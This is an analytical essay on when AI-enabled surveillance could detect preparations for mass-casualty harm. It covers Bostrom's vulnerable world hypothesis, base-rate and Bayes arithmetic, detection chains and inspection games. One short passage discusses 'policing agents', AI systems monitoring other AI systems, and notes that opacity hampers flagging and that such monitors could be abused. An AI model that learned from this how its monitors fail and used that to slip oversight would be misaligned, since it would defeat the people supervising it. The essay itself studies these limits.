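# When AI-Enabled Surveillance of Dangerous Activity Can Work, and When It Would Fail

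## What surveillance against large-scale harm has to do

AI-enabled surveillance means collecting data on people, organisations or machines and using artificial intelligence to decide what deserves attention. Most of it serves ordinary purposes such as catching fraud. A harder use is preventing rare events that could kill thousands or millions of people: an engineered pandemic, a covert nuclear weapon, a mass-casualty attack, or the development of an AI system that its makers cannot control. Finding the culprit afterwards does little good. Somebody has to notice the preparations, understand them and act before the harm happens, which requires a detection chain: observe, flag, review, obtain authority, and intervene in time.

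### One order through the chain

In a hypothetical case, a man with some training in biology rents a workshop, registers a company and orders laboratory supplies for an attack. Schools, breweries and diagnostic laboratories buy the same supplies.

A surveillance system first needs somebody to record the purchase. It can observe a purchase from a firm that keeps customer records and screens them, but not one from a second-hand dealer who keeps none. Coverage is the share of the dangerous activity that passes through places the system can observe. It is easiest to achieve at a chokepoint, which is a material, service or facility that the activity needs and that few parties supply. Watching a chokepoint also gives a buyer a reason to look for a way around it. Moving from a watched route to an unwatched one is called displacement.

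Next, software reads the order and flags it or lets it pass. Its sensitivity, or detection probability, is the chance that it flags a real case within its view, and its false-positive rate is the chance that it flags an innocent one. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. If one of fifty flagged orders is part of a plot, precision is 2 per cent. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the watched population engaged in the dangerous activity. When plotters are very rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms.

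An employee of the supplier then reviews the flagged order and calls the customer. Usually there is an ordinary explanation. If there isn't, the firm makes a referral, a report of a suspected threat from a company or agency to the police or another authority. An employee who believes a false explanation can miss a real threat as easily as the software could. The police need legal grounds to search the workshop, and an odd order for lawful goods may not be enough.

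All of this has to fit inside the lead time, the interval between the first observable sign and the harm. If it does, the police can carry out an interdiction, which means physically stopping the attempt before it succeeds. Deterrence takes fewer resources because it works by making people expect capture and punishment, but it does not stop an undeterrable actor, someone who would attempt mass harm even if certain of being caught.

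Surveillance stops an attempt only if all five steps work. If each step works 90 per cent of the time, given that the step before it worked, surveillance stops 0.9⁵ of attempts, or 59 per cent. To stop 99 per cent, each step would have to work about 99.8 per cent of the time. Stopping 59 per cent of bombings would save a great many lives, but that rate is too low for a pathogen that needs only one release, because a single missed customer could cause the full harm.

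### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known case for extreme surveillance as a way to prevent large-scale harm. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one so far by luck. His example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce.

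Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

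Bostrom uses the term "Type-1 vulnerability" for a situation in which mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups. This could happen if someone discovered an easy method that used widely available materials, and word of it spread. Harsh penalties would fail because, he thinks, more than one person in a million plausibly belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that cannot be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. States would therefore have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack.

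Bostrom gives no count to support the figure of one in a million, but the exact figure matters less than one might expect. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would need to devastate civilisation, and he suggests treating each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. On that assumption, he estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The range from 1 to 8,000 spans 3.9 orders of magnitude, and halving 8,000 removes 0.3 of them, or about 8 per cent, which is consistent with his estimate.

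If we apply the same calculation to surveillance, which Bostrom does not do, a system that stopped 90 per cent of those 8,000 people would cut their number by one order of magnitude and the risk by about a quarter. One that stopped 99 per cent would cut the risk by about half. The assumption only expresses ignorance, and firmer knowledge of a particular technology would replace it. Still, it shows why he asks for policing of "extremely high reliability", since a merely good system would leave most of the risk in place.

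Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" (the name is deliberately Orwellian) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a human officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Software and people monitor the officers to prevent abuse.

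Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to around US$140 per person a year. That figure is a threshold, not an estimate of what the system would cost. He also assumes that the technology performs well, listing benefits such as the near-elimination of many crimes on the condition that the system "works as advertised".

He is more open about error than most of his critics acknowledge. He expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, a precision of about 1 per cent. A milder policy would bar people under weak suspicion from the relevant equipment and materials. How many false alarms a society can tolerate depends a good deal on what happens to the people it flags.

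Bostrom says that his argument adds a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but he leaves most of the reasons against them outside his scope and offers "no judgment about the overall balance".

### The conditions for success

Whether interception could work depends, in Bostrom's account, on three questions. How long does it take to deploy the technology destructively? How observable are the actions involved? Can an observer distinguish them from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit? The invented order adds coverage, evasion and authority, which gives six conditions:

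1. Preparation lasts long enough for the whole detection chain to run.
2. Preparation leaves signs that an instrument or a person can pick up.
3. Those signs differ enough from permitted behaviour for software and reviewers to separate the two, with a tolerable number of missed plots and false alarms.
4. Enough of the dangerous activity passes through places under observation.
5. The signs survive an opponent who knows about the system and tries to disguise his conduct or move it elsewhere.
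6. Somebody has the legal power to look and to intervene, and uses it in time.

The Panopticon scenario assumes that everyone wears a tag and that the officers already have their powers, but few real systems start with that coverage or authority.

Strength on one condition can make up for weakness on another, as when long preparation gives a poor detector many chances to flag a plot. Suppose a plot needs ten purchases and the software has only a 30 per cent chance of flagging each. If the chances are independent, the software flags at least one purchase in 97 per cent of such plots (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But a cover story that explains one purchase may well explain the other nine. The chances are then not independent, and the benefit of having ten of them shrinks towards zero.

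Bostrom worries most about having too little time to respond. A laboratory may publish a result one week and a blogger may explain its destructive use the next, which could leave only hours or days. Nobody can build a reliable surveillance system that quickly, so he considers building the capability in advance and keeping it mostly idle. He concedes that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intends that outcome.

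### Objections and replies

Catherine Brewer's *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (2022) concludes that ubiquitous worldwide surveillance is not a good idea, partly because perhaps hardly anyone wants mass destruction. Groups that use terror for a political end may settle for something less, and those who want destruction for its own sake are few and probably not very competent. Bostrom answers that once mass destruction is easy, a tiny fraction of a large population is enough to cause it. He points to Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons. Brewer's objection is strong for the present, when mass killing still takes skill and equipment, but it is weaker against Bostrom because he is writing about a future in which it might take neither.

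The power to watch everyone could itself become the catastrophe. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, treat the hypothesis as the most dramatic sign yet that an uncritical logic of security leads to planetary surveillance and pre-emptive policing. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the scholar Steven Feldstein's observation that even democracies with robust oversight often fail to protect rights in their surveillance programmes. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2025), in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that totalitarian rule may produce the very people the system is meant to stop. He names the effect after a scientist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whom the Cultural Revolution turns against humanity. A novel is weak evidence of how often repression radicalises people. And by Bostrom's own calculation,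 even doubling the residual would raise the risk by only about 8 per cent, so tyranny itself seems the more serious of the two dangers.

Bostrom replies that a careful design could require several independent parties to consent before the system operates, and could show each official only the information needed for a decision. He also argues that a project begun in calm conditions might prevent a worse one begun in panic. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" is possible, with very strong guarantees both for liberties and for the suppression of catastrophic risks. He finds it curious that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency have done relatively little harm to individuals, given how much they know. But he notes that Apple does not have life-and-death power over him. A state that intercepts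 plotters would need something close to that power. Nielsen does not yet have a design, and he doubts that the benefits of Bostrom's scheme outweigh its downsides.

The third objection is that technology could reduce the danger without surveillance. Good vaccines and protective equipment could make an engineered pathogen survivable, and Bostrom himself favours speeding up protective inventions relative to dangerous ones. Ćirković wants researchers to map the space of possible technologies so that they can identify those that could destroy civilisation and avoid developing them. Bostrom replies that steering technology can delay the danger but fails where destruction keeps a lasting advantage over defence.

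That is true almost by definition, since a Type-1 vulnerability is one that ordinary defences cannot handle. People mostly argue from intuition about whether any real technology will ever fit the definition. Nielsen recalls Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and still insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's mistake is a reason not to dismiss the possibility confidently, but it does not show that a black ball exists. Until somebody can point to one, the case for universal surveillance is much weaker than the case for watching a few dangerous materials and services.

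### What AI changes

For most of history, surveillance was limited by how many people were available to read what it collected. The Stasi, the East German secret police, needed people to go through what its informants and microphones picked up. Nielsen thinks that Apple now knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the median citizen, and companies gather such data in the normal course of business. AI makes it cheaper to read data that has already been collected. Software can read every order form a supplier receives, while a clerk would sample a few. Bostrom argues that the Panopticon may soon be affordable because of this and because the prices of cameras, transmission, storage and computing are falling.

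AI does not remove several limits on surveillance. It can't analyze activity that no sensor records, and if the plotter's order and the brewer's order are identical, neither a person nor an AI can tell them apart without more data. Encryption still hides messages from anyone who collects them in transit, which is one reason Bostrom is less sure about the digital world than the physical one. This isn't a problem in the Panopticon, where the cameras record the screen. A better classifier also does not give the police a warrant. Using AI to read more data can even make the later steps worse by sending many more flags to the same number of reviewers and judges.

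### People, organisations, states and machines

The invented customer is an individual, and individuals are the hardest group to watch because there are billions of them and nearly all are innocent. The few who are dangerous may not care about punishment. Organisations are easier to watch because there are fewer of them, and they hold licences and keep records. Laboratories and suppliers are also easier to deter because they have a business to lose. Most of Bostrom's more modest proposals target organisations. He suggests tracking key biological materials and equipment, monitoring scientists within laboratories, having suppliers check customers more strictly, and having a small number of closely monitored firms provide DNA synthesis as a service. He warns that such measures protect against only some scenarios, and perhaps only for a time.

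States pose a different problem. In Bostrom's Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have strong incentives to do enormous damage, as when a nuclear first strike looks safe. A government's ability to watch its own citizens does not help there, and he thinks it could make things worse, since strong control at home has historically contributed to wars abroad. Other states or international inspectors have to do the monitoring, and they usually depend on the consent of the government they are checking.

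AI systems are the newest target of surveillance. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) raises the possibility of "policing agents", AI systems that would monitor other AI systems in real time and intervene when behaviour crosses a set threshold of risk. In principle, this could shorten the detection chain to almost nothing, because one program can halt another without waiting for a search warrant. The difficulty would then lie in the flagging step, because many AI systems are so opaque that it is hard to define which behaviour counts as anomalous or harmful. The policing agents could also be abused.

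## The arithmetic of finding rare plotters

Suppose that 100 people in a country of 100 million are preparing mass-casualty attacks, and the government runs software over everybody's records to find them. Suppose also, generously, that the software has a sensitivity of 99 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Defense Department funded research on a data-analysis programme called Total Information Awareness. *Information Awareness* (Jensen, Rattigan and Blau, 2003) reports that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, told Congress it thought an error rate of 0.1 per cent unachievable in practice.

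The software flags 99 of the 100 plotters. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the 99,999,900 innocent people, which is about 100,000. Precision, the share of flagged people who are plotters, is therefore 99 out of roughly 100,100, or about 0.1 per cent.

### Bayes' rule

The general formula is Bayes' rule, a theorem that turns the chance of a flag given a plotter into the chance of a plotter given a flag:

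precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

The numerator is the share of the population who are flagged plotters, and the denominator is the share who are flagged at all. Because only one person in a million is a plotter, innocent people make up most of the denominator however high the sensitivity is. Raising sensitivity from 99 to 100 per cent adds one real flag and leaves precision at 0.1 per cent. To reach 10 per cent precision at 99 per cent sensitivity, the software can raise only nine false flags for each real one, or 891 in all. That requires a false-positive rate of about 9 in a million, less than a hundredth of the assumed rate.

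A flag is still strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds that somebody is a plotter by 990 (the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate). But if the odds were a million to one against before the flag, they are still about a thousand to one against after it. People who hear "0.1 per cent false positives" often think a flagged person is 99.9 per cent certain to be guilty. Pollanen (2025) points out in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* that this is the prosecutor's fallacy.

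Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described the same problem in computer security. He considered software that searches a small network's logs for break-ins, and assumed a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion appearing in ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70 per cent of intrusions, that share would fall only to 58 per cent. If it caught them all but had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the share would fall to about 2 per cent. His base rate, 20 in a million, is 20 times that of the plotters.

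Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though the best came close to meeting the requirement. Those detectors are 25 years old, so we can learn little from them about current software, but the requirement has not changed.

### Testing twice and watching fewer people

An agency can raise precision by giving everyone it flags a follow-up test, or by screening only people who pass through a chokepoint. The table shows both methods applied to the same country. The follow-up test has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The chokepoint is used by 50,000 people, 10 of them plotters.

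| Method | Real flags | False flags | Precision | Plotters missed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test on everyone | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Follow-up test, independent errors | 89 | 100 | 47% | 11 |
| Follow-up test that repeats a tenth of the false flags | 89 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 11 |
| One test at the chokepoint | 10 | 50 | 17% | 90 |

The 47 per cent figure holds only if the two tests wrongly flag different innocent people. Suppose the first test flags a chemistry teacher because of what she buys. A better program that reads the same receipts may well flag her again, and if it does the same to one in ten of the innocent people the first test flagged, precision falls below 1 per cent. Errors are more likely to be independent when the follow-up draws on new information, such as a licensing register or a conversation with the teacher's employer, than when a different model reads the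 same file.

The 17 per cent figure assumes that the ten plotters stay among the 50,000. If they learn about the screening and buy elsewhere, precision falls to zero while the false flags continue. The results also depend on whether plotters need to pass through the chokepoint. If all 100 had to, the same test would have a precision of about 66 per cent and would miss only one of them. Screening at a chokepoint that most plotters can avoid still gives the agency a list of suspects, but it misses most of the danger.

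Independent errors can also work against the agency, because each new screening then flags mostly different innocent people. The Association for Computing Machinery calculated that monthly screening of the whole US population at 99.9 per cent accuracy could wrongly identify three million people a year. Jensen and colleagues object that the calculation treats each month's errors as largely independent. A teacher with odd purchases in March probably has odd purchases in April too, so the software would flag many of the same people again. They think this inflates the total as much as tenfold. A total one-tenth the size would still mean 300,000 people wrongly identified each year.

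Jensen and colleagues object more broadly that critics picture a system that examines each record in isolation, gives a yes or no, and runs only once. A better system could use connections between people, rank those people by suspicion, and collect more data only on those near the top. These changes greatly improved accuracy in a simulation of a hypothetical system. Jensen and colleagues describe their model as extremely simple and meant for illustration, so it doesn't establish how much a real agency would gain.

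Tracing connections between people helps most against groups and does little against someone who works alone. Once investigators confirm one member of a group, they can follow his contacts to accomplices whom the first test missed. Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, relies on this method to find the plotters whom a sequence of tests would otherwise miss.

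### Coincidences in large data

Collecting more data and requiring many matches before flagging anyone may not reduce false positives as much as an agency hopes, as Pollanen, a mathematician at Trent University in Canada, shows. In his example, the system checks 1,000 yes-or-no attributes of each person, such as having visited a location of interest. An innocent person matches each attribute by chance 0.5 per cent of the time. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is 0.005¹⁵, or about 3 in 10³⁵, so an innocent person would practically never match all 15.

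But the system flags anyone who matches *any* 15 attributes, and there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15 from 1,000. The average innocent person matches five. In a city of a million innocent people, about 226 match 15 or more and trigger false alerts. This calculation assumes that matches are independent. In practice they cluster, because somebody who lives near one location of interest often passes several others, and this increases the number of false alerts.

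Pollanen also derives a critical population size, the number of innocent people at which a system should expect its first false alert. Let λ be the average number of chance matches, and let the system flag anyone with c times that many. The critical size then grows roughly as √λ × e^(λD), where D = c ln c − c + 1. Because the growth is exponential, a modest change in the data can take a system from almost no false alerts to regular ones. The formula gives only the scale, but for the city, dividing a million by 226 puts the critical size at about 4,400 people.

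His conclusion that adjusting the threshold cannot prevent failure beyond a critical scale is too strong as a verdict on surveillance, because his model counts a single false alert as failure, and an agency can tolerate many. Raising the threshold also works very well in his own example. If an alert requires 20 matches instead of 15, the Poisson distribution he uses (a standard model for counts of rare events) gives about 0.35 false alerts per million people.

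Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity. Pollanen states that his main analysis does not cover the detection of real targets, so it cannot show by how much. We can estimate the loss roughly by assuming that plotters' matches also follow a Poisson distribution. If the average plotter matches 30 attributes, a threshold of 20 still catches 98 per cent of plotters. If the average plotter matches 15, it catches about 12 per cent. The share caught depends on how much plotters differ from everyone else, which cannot be worked out from a theorem about innocent people.

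A related problem is that a system with a fixed threshold flags more innocent people as its data grow. Pollanen imagines a border system that begins with 100 attributes, each matched by chance 1 per cent of the time, and flags anyone with five matches. If the data grow by 50 per cent a year, he estimates that the system would work for about four years. That estimate is generous. The system would flag about 3,700 in every million travellers on the first day, and after four years the average innocent traveller would have five matches and more than half of all travellers would be flagged. The agency could raise the threshold as the data grew, and it would lose little if plotters matched the new attributes far more often than other people did, but attributes that plotters match no more often than anyone else would only add noise.

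False alerts also fall unevenly. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 people each, whose residents behave the same way. The authorities watch one more closely, so its residents are four times as likely to match any given attribute. If the system checks 100 attributes and flags anyone who matches at least three, it produces about 1,400 false alerts in the lightly watched neighbourhood and about 32,300, or 23 times as many, in the heavily watched one.

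### The chance that nobody gets through

A system with a tolerable number of false alarms may still miss too many plotters. If n independent attempts each have a chance m of escaping detection, the chance that none escapes is (1 − m)ⁿ. For 100 attempts and a miss rate of 1 per cent, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the system would probably miss at least one. A 99 per cent chance of detecting all 100 would require a miss rate of about 1 in 10,000.

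That target applies to the whole detection chain, because a plotter whom the software flags and the police release has also got through. If each of five steps caught 90 per cent of the plotters who reached it, about 41 of the 100 would get through. For a combined miss rate of 1 in 10,000, each step could miss only about 1 in 50,000. It is hard to imagine an office reviewing files or approving warrants that consistently.

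The follow-up test that raised precision to 47 per cent makes this problem worse. It clears 10 per cent of the plotters who reach it, so the two tests together miss 11 in 100, and the chance of catching all 100 plotters drops to about 1 in 100,000. An agency could instead flag anyone who fails *either* test. If the tests' errors are independent, only one plotter in 1,000 would escape both, and the chance of catching all 100 would rise to about 90 per cent. But the agency would then have to apply both tests to everybody and deal with some 200,000 false flags.

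Two assumptions in the calculation are somewhat doubtful. It counts every missed attempt as a successful attack, although many plotters are incompetent. If only one undetected attempt in ten would work, the chance that no attack succeeds rises from 37 to about 90 per cent. The calculation also treats misses as independent, but attempts may share a weakness in the system, such as a supplier who keeps no records. Misses would then cluster, so a year with none would be more likely, but several plotters may get through in a bad year. The average number of misses is a reasonable measure of the damage from bombings, but for a pathogen the chance of *any* miss matters more.

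### Too few plots to learn from

The error rates so far have been assumptions, and software meant to achieve them is usually trained on past cases. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argue that terrorism offers too few. Jonas was an engineer at IBM and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. By "predictive data mining" they mean searching large databases for statistical patterns that might reveal a future terrorist. Companies that look for credit card fraud can learn from many thousands of known frauds a year, but major terrorist attacks occur only once or twice every few years, and each differs in planning and execution.

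Without past patterns, an agency might look for anything unusual. Jonas and Harper think this could do worse than searching at random, because terrorists can act as normally as possible while innocent people are unusual in many ways. Tests of intrusion detectors give some support to the worry about relying on past patterns. Axelsson reports that in an evaluation for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, detection rates fell sharply for kinds of attack that were new to the software.

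Jonas and Harper would rather start from known suspects. Two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had known links to al-Qaeda before the attacks. They rented a home together in San Diego, and al-Hazmi was listed in the telephone directory. Other hijackers shared addresses, telephone numbers and frequent-flyer accounts, so a search that began with these two men could have led to more of the group. In terms of Bayes' rule, following leads works because the base rate of terrorists is far higher among a known terrorist's associates than among the general public.

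Jonas and Harper's main example of pattern-searching comes from Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint. After the 11 September attacks, he searched for people in America with traits that he thought suggested terrorism, including religion and ethnicity. His final list of 1,200 people contained five of the 19 hijackers. Jonas and Harper stress that more than 99 per cent of the list was wrong. That figure understates how useful the list was, since five in 1,200 is more than 60,000 times the rate of hijackers in a population of 300 million, and the FBI could have looked into 1,200 people. Their much stronger objection is that Asher chose the traits after the hijackers had been identified, so his list doesn't show what he would have found on 10 September.

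Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, answered Jonas and Harper in testimony to the US Senate. He argued that software can learn from the more common acts that precede an attack, such as identity theft, weapons purchases and the use of front companies. Separate detectors could look for each act, and analysts could combine the results. "Red teams", experts who plan attacks as terrorists would, could supply further patterns. This is a sensible way to get training data, but most identity thieves are not terrorists, so the method finds terrorists only if few other people combine several of these acts. Nobody outside government could check whether that was true. In written answers for the same hearing (2007), Harper said that secrecy made it difficult to determine which programmes used data mining, let alone whether they worked.

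Language models weaken the argument about training. Because they have already learned from an enormous amount of text, an analyst can describe a suspicious kind of purchase in ordinary words and use a model to look for it. The model may need only a handful of past cases, or none. It can also take into account a plausible explanation for the purchase, which a keyword list cannot.

The shortage of cases also makes it hard for the agency to measure how well the model works. If a detector makes no errors in n trials, a rule of thumb gives 95 per cent confidence that its true error rate is below about 3/n. To establish a false-positive rate below 9 in a million, the agency would need to test the model on about 330,000 innocent records, which are easy to find, without it flagging any. To establish a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 real plots, and the model would have to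 flag every one. If the model caught all of 20 real plots, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. The agency can invent thousands of plots for testing, but success on those shows only that the model recognises the plots its testers thought of.

Jonas and Harper's argument is now much less convincing as a claim that nobody could build a useful detector, but it is more convincing as a reason to distrust anyone who claims to know the detector's sensitivity. A language model also doesn't change the base rate.

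### How many false alarms are tolerable

Investigating flags is worthwhile if the harm it prevents, in money terms, exceeds the cost of handling all of them. Let H be the harm from one attack, v the chance that investigating a real plotter stops him, and c the average cost of handling a flag, including the harm to innocent people. The agency can accept up to about vH/c false flags for each real one.

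If a plot would kill ten people and each life is valued at US$10 million, H is US$100 million. If v is one half and a review costs US$500, the limit is about 100,000 false flags per plotter. The software at the start of this section produces about 1,000, so even a precision of 0.1 per cent is good enough by this measure. If the police instead detain everyone who is flagged, and each wrongful detention does US$1 million of harm, the limit drops to about 50. These values are all invented, but under most changes to them the limit would still be much higher for a phone call than for detention.

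The tolerable number of wrongful detentions grows in proportion to the harm. For a pathogen that would kill a million people, the formula allows about five million per plotter, far more than the hundred innocents that Bostrom expects a frightened public to accept. Most people would not endorse that, and they would be right to suspect the formula. It assumes that a large enough benefit can always outweigh people's rights, and it relies on guesses about H and v that nobody can check. It also leaves out milder responses, such as a supplier holding back a shipment while it checks a licence, which would delay most innocent customers by only a few days.

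Reviewers may stop trusting alerts long before the money runs out. Axelsson found no experiments on how computer-security staff respond to false alarms, but he cites studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggest that most people have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every alert is expensive and ignoring alerts makes the system useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative. Waiting is sensible when an intruder can do only limited damage in the meantime, but it uses up lead time, which may be short in a mass-casualty plot.

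The public may tolerate many more false alarms than reviewers do. Wernick, Medlar, Söderholm and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, surveyed 1,550 Finns about automated traveller screening. Each respondent read how many false alarms the screening had produced among 200 passengers, then chose whether to put security or privacy first. The researchers estimated from the answers that people would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers. For comparison, they cite an estimate that passenger screening in the European Union would produce 500,000 false alarms a year at 99.9 per cent accuracy.

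Respondents' approval did not detectably depend on whether the screening had found no real threats or as many as four, though it should have under any weighing of benefits against harms. Trust in the police is also unusually high in Finland, and no respondent saw more than 30 false alarms. At a rate of 26 in 200, screening a country of 100 million would flag 13 million people, and I doubt that many respondents meant to approve of that.

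AI could make review much cheaper, and the best use of the savings may be to reduce misses. Suppose the agency loosens its first test so that it misses only one plotter in 20,000 but flags 5 per cent of innocent people, or five million. Human review at US$500 each would cost US$2.5 billion, while a language model at US$1 per file would cost US$5 million. But to keep the combined miss rate at 1 in 10,000, the model could wrongly clear only about one plotter in 20,000. If it cleared one in a hundred, the chance of stopping all 100 attempts would fall back to about 36 per cent.

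## Models of opponents who adapt

A plotter who learns that software scans purchase records may give up, buy elsewhere or disguise the order. A detector's error rates on past cases are therefore a poor guide to how well it will work once people respond to it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, helps predict which response to expect.

### A simple inspection game

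Suppose the manager of a chemical plant could secretly make a banned substance. He gains b if nobody notices, loses c if an inspector catches him, and gets nothing if he complies. If the inspector catches violations with probability p, violating is worth (1 − p)b − pc to him on average. He does better by complying when

p > b ÷ (b + c)

With b = 1 and c = 9, a detection probability just above 10 per cent is enough to deter the manager. If the prize is as large as the penalty, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. A heavier penalty can therefore substitute for more inspections, provided the manager expects to face it. He also responds to the detection probability he believes in, which may differ from the real one.

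False alarms weaken deterrence. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes games in which the inspector sometimes misses a violation and sometimes accuses an innocent party. If a manager who complies has a 5 per cent chance of wrongful punishment, he loses an average of 0.45 by complying, and the threshold for deterring him rises from 10 to 14.5 per cent.

Slow detection also weakens deterrence. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a critical time, the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. A state that already has a bomb may be too dangerous to punish, so only detection before that point would count towards p. Inspectors who eventually find 40 per cent of violations, but only 8 per cent in time, would fall short of the 10 per cent threshold.

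Inspections also cost money. If the manager always complies, the inspector has reason to skip inspections, which then gives the manager reason to cheat. *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* finds that when both sides choose at the same time, no equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own) makes compliance certain. An inspector who announces a strategy in advance and credibly commits to it can deter violations with certainty. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership.

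### Attackers who do not fear capture

As c shrinks towards zero, the threshold rises towards 100 per cent. An actor who cannot be deterred goes ahead even then, so surveillance can stop him only if it leads to interdiction.

Imagine 1,000 potential attackers, of whom 990 have the manager's payoffs and 10 cannot be deterred. At a detection probability of 5 per cent, all of them try and, on average, 950 succeed. At 15 per cent, the 990 give up and an average of 8.5 of the other ten succeed. Raising detection to 90 per cent prevents only another 7.5 attacks. For ordinary crime, that further increase may not be worth the money, because the first one already prevented almost all the successful attacks. It matters much more for a pathogen that needs only one release, but it still isn't enough, since on average one of the ten succeeds.

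Deterrence may work on some people who seem undeterrable. Shan and Zhuang (2014) note in *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* that suicide bombers may give their lives for a cause and still care whether the attack succeeds. Their leaders and a state that supplies the weapon may fear retaliation.

In their model, a group values a successful attack at v and pays a to acquire one bomb and smuggle it into a port. Without retaliation, the attempt is worthwhile unless the chance of detection exceeds 1 − a/v. If a is 5 per cent of v, the threshold is 95 per cent. Inspectors who find 90 per cent of the bombs in the containers they check would fall short even if they checked every container. If retaliation would inflict a loss of half of v on the group whether the attack succeeds or fails, the threshold falls to 45 per cent, which inspectors can reach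 by checking half the containers.

Those values are invented, but *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* (2011) finds the same pattern using publicly available data. Deterrence probably requires inspecting every container unless there is a credible threat of severe retaliation, in which case partial inspection may be enough.

Shan and Zhuang point out that a government may not carry out its threat to retaliate. Retaliation may be too expensive, the public may not reward it, or backing down may do little harm to the government's reputation. If smugglers realize this, the required level of inspection rises again. The threat also does little to deter a lone attacker who has no sponsor and expects to die.

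### Moving to another route

Suppose a smuggler can choose between two ports. Inspectors detect 90 per cent of attempts at one and 20 per cent at the other. If the ports are equally convenient and he knows the rates, he uses the second, so his chance of being detected is 20 per cent. Better sensors that raise the first port's rate to 99 per cent would not change that. If detection rises in proportion to spending, dividing the original budget evenly would give 55 per cent at both ports, nearly tripling his chance of being detected.

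Real routes are seldom perfect substitutes. Suppose the smuggler values success at 100, and that using the first port costs him 5 while using the second costs 30, because he needs a longer journey and new accomplices. With an 80 per cent chance of success, the second port is worth 80 − 30 = 50 to him. He prefers the first until its detection rate passes 45 per cent, so better sensors there help only up to that point. A chokepoint is valuable to the extent that the ways around it are expensive, slow or likely to fail.

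The agency may not see this problem in its own records. Seizures at the first port fall to zero whether smugglers have given up or moved to the second, and the agency needs data from the second port to tell which happened. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, similarly warns that governments should design export controls with the alternative paths in mind.

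An opponent can also wait for a safer moment, as von Stengel shows in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014). In his model, an inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period, and the violator can count them. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the violator behaves while visits remain and cheats once they run out. For a single planned theft of nuclear material with a penalty nine times the gain, von Stengel's formulas give a 52 per cent chance that an inspector with one visit in twelve months will use it with at least a month left. With three visits, the chance of using them all that early falls to about 7 per cent. The inspector normally doesn't know how many thefts have already succeeded, but the schedule does not depend on that number.

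### What to announce and what to hide

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the inspector two aims: to deter violations and, if they happen anyway, to detect them with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible. Inspections must be publicized to deter people, but secrecy often helps detection, because a violator who knows what the sensors can see will try to stay out of their view. Montgomery notes that governments with secret nuclear programmes can learn from better satellite imagery which kinds of facility outsiders find easily.

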